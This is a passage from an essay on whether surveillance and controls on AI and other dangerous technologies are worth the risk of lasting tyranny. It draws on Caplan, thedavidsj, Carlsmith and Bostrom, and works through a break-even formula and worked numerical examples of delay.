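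Surveillance might also create new attackers. Ćirković names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković thinks a significant part of the apocalyptic residual consists of people whom totalitarianism has radicalised. If he is right, increasing surveillance would create more enemies, which would seem to justify increasing it further.

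A novel is weak evidence for how common this is. But if surveillance stopped 99% of attempts and doubled the number of people making them, the yearly risk in the first example would be 2% instead of 1%, still far below 63%. If it stopped only half of the attempts, doubling their number would cancel the whole benefit. The effect is therefore most worrying when a system is harsh enough to make people hate it but fails to catch many of them.

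### Totalitarianism as a catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats lasting totalitarianism as a global disaster in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in a book on such disasters edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly over the next thousand years, that is a risk of about one in 20,000 each year.

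Past totalitarian governments did not last nearly so long. In an earlier extract, on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their people after Stalin and Mao died. He argues that a totalitarian state needs successors as committed as its founder. While free countries exist, it has to let its future leaders see how people live there, or it will fall dangerously far behind. Those leaders may then lose faith in the system. A world government would have no free rivals, so it might not have this problem. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and he is especially frightened that exaggerated fears of doomsday might cause it.

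This argument applies more to a single world authority than to Plan A, which would leave the United States and China as rivals. Caplan also discounts the risks that such control would reduce. In 2008 he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, though the book also covered AI. He also said he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) reports that the chapter also claims totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously. If so, tyranny might reduce some risks.

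The advice organisation 80,000 Hours shares part of Caplan's concern. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that institutions built to stop the misuse of powerful technology could centralise power, which totalitarians might then capture. The organisation doesn't think this is particularly likely, because totalitarians would face serious technical problems and resistance from their own citizens and the rest of the world.

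Thierer makes a similar charge against AI regulation. In September 2023, he wrote on the Technology Liberation Front blog that some policymakers seemed ready to accept authoritarian control of computing and science, which he called "a very real existential risk", to avoid a hypothetical one from powerful AI. He is right that authoritarian governments are real and that superintelligence did not exist when he wrote. But a permanent government that controls the world's computing is hypothetical too, so a fair comparison would use forecasts of both risks.

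thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, makes that comparison more carefully. The essay criticises people who say that we can either accept a very large risk from AI or slow it down at a trivial cost. The cost depends on how governments slow it down. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would have enormous power, and might use it to make an authoritarian society permanent, especially at a time when democracies are weakening. The writer thinks the result could plausibly be worse than human extinction, because it could include vast suffering.

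The writer, who says they played a leading part in advising the U.S. government on chip exports, also challenges the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations, so nobody has to monitor how people use the electricity. An AI chip is more like the electricity, since people use it directly for thousands of purposes. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Researchers who design sealed computers and network fingerprints are more hopeful, at least about large training runs. The writer opposes draconian measures but supports some export controls and checks on customers.

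### The break-even condition

These arguments all compare two risks, and a simple formula can show what the comparison depends on. Let r be the amount by which a control lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and C the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let t be the amount by which the control raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and Y the loss from that tyranny. The control is worth having if

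r × C > t × Y

People who accept this formula can still disagree completely. *Taking control* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. An alarmed reader might choose 20%. The sceptical reader in the table chooses 1% and is more afraid of governments.

| | Alarmed reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the control | 20% | 1% |
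| Share of that chance the control removes | half | half |
| r, in percentage points | 10 | 0.5 |
| C, in arbitrary units | 100 | 100 |
| t, in percentage points | 2 | 5 |
| Y, in the same units | 50 | 100 |
| Expected benefit, r × C | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, t × Y | 1 | 5 |

The alarmed reader finds that the benefit is ten times the harm, and the sceptic finds the reverse. If they swapped views about tyranny but kept their own views about AI, neither would change sides. The alarmed reader would weigh a benefit of 10 against a harm of 5, and the sceptic a benefit of 0.5 against a harm of 1. With these numbers, arguing about how dangerous AI is would do more to settle the dispute than arguing about how dangerous governments are. But someone who agreed with thedavidsj that tyranny could be worse than extinction might set Y at 300. At the sceptic's 5 points, the harm would then be 15, which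 is more than the alarmed reader's benefit of 10 and enough to change that reader's mind.

Nobody has good data for t. Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years and every possible cause, so it isn't an estimate of what one AI law would add. The value of t could even be negative if Bostrom is right that a careful system might replace a worse one, and r could be negative too if his critic is right that a surveillance state would go looking for terrible weapons.

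The formula also leaves out the privacy that people would lose even if no tyrant came to power. Someone who believes that a state must never spy on everyone, whatever the benefits, won't accept the multiplication. Togelius comes close to this view.

The formula works best when we apply it to each extra step of control. Suppose that limits on data centres would reduce catastrophic risk by 6 points and increase the risk of tyranny by 0.2 points, and that scanners in every home would then reduce the first risk by another 2 points and increase the second by another 3. If the two disasters are equally bad, the formula justifies the limits but not the scanners. Somebody who judged both measures together might accept the scanners by mistake, because the package would remove 8 points of risk and add only 3.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person can be very frightened of AI and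 still reject perfect enforcement.

### Enforcement that buys time

A rule with gaps can't keep a dangerous technology away for ever, but it may only need to do so until a good defence arrives. If the police stop 99% of attempts in the first example, the average wait for a catastrophe rises from one year to a hundred. The total risk before the defence arrives is then about 5% if it takes five years, and 39% if it takes 50.

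In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, lists "capability restraint" alongside progress on safety and better evaluation of risk as things that would help people develop advanced AI safely. Restraint is more useful when it gives safety researchers time to catch up.

Even a short delay can greatly reduce risk when dangerous abilities are spreading quickly. Suppose that 1,000 people can cause a catastrophe today, and that their number grows steadily by a factor of ten every two years. Each has a one in a million chance of causing one in any given year. A defence will arrive in six years, when a million people would be capable without controls. The total risk until then would be about 58%. If controls on chips or on new open-weight models hold the number at 1,000 for the first two years, the risk falls to about 8%. If they hold it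 there for four years, the risk is about 1%. The controls in this example don't block any attacks, and reduce the risk only by delaying the growth in the number of people who could attempt one.

Bostrom is known for the freedom tag, but he also recommends modest measures of this kind. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, instead of manufacturers selling everyone a machine that makes it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs, and suppliers could check who their customers are. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. But he thinks even a month's delay could be important if a technology stays dangerous until a defence is ready.

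If the controls in the example also delayed the defence by two years, the risk would be 58% again and the delay would be useless. His critic thinks this will often happen, because governments can't tell dangerous research from protective research, and because law-abiding people obey controls while dangerous people don't. A ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium would stop a company that wanted to run power stations, but probably not North Korea. Rules on AI could go wrong in the same way if they kept the best models from people who repair software or design vaccines.

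The risk of tyranny also depends on how long the control lasts. If a control system has a 0.2% chance each year of turning into a tyranny, the risk is about 1% over six years and almost 10% over fifty. A short period of control is therefore much safer than a permanent one, if it really ends. Legislators can write an expiry date into the law, but they can also restore the power after it expires, as the European Union did with the voluntary scanning of messages.
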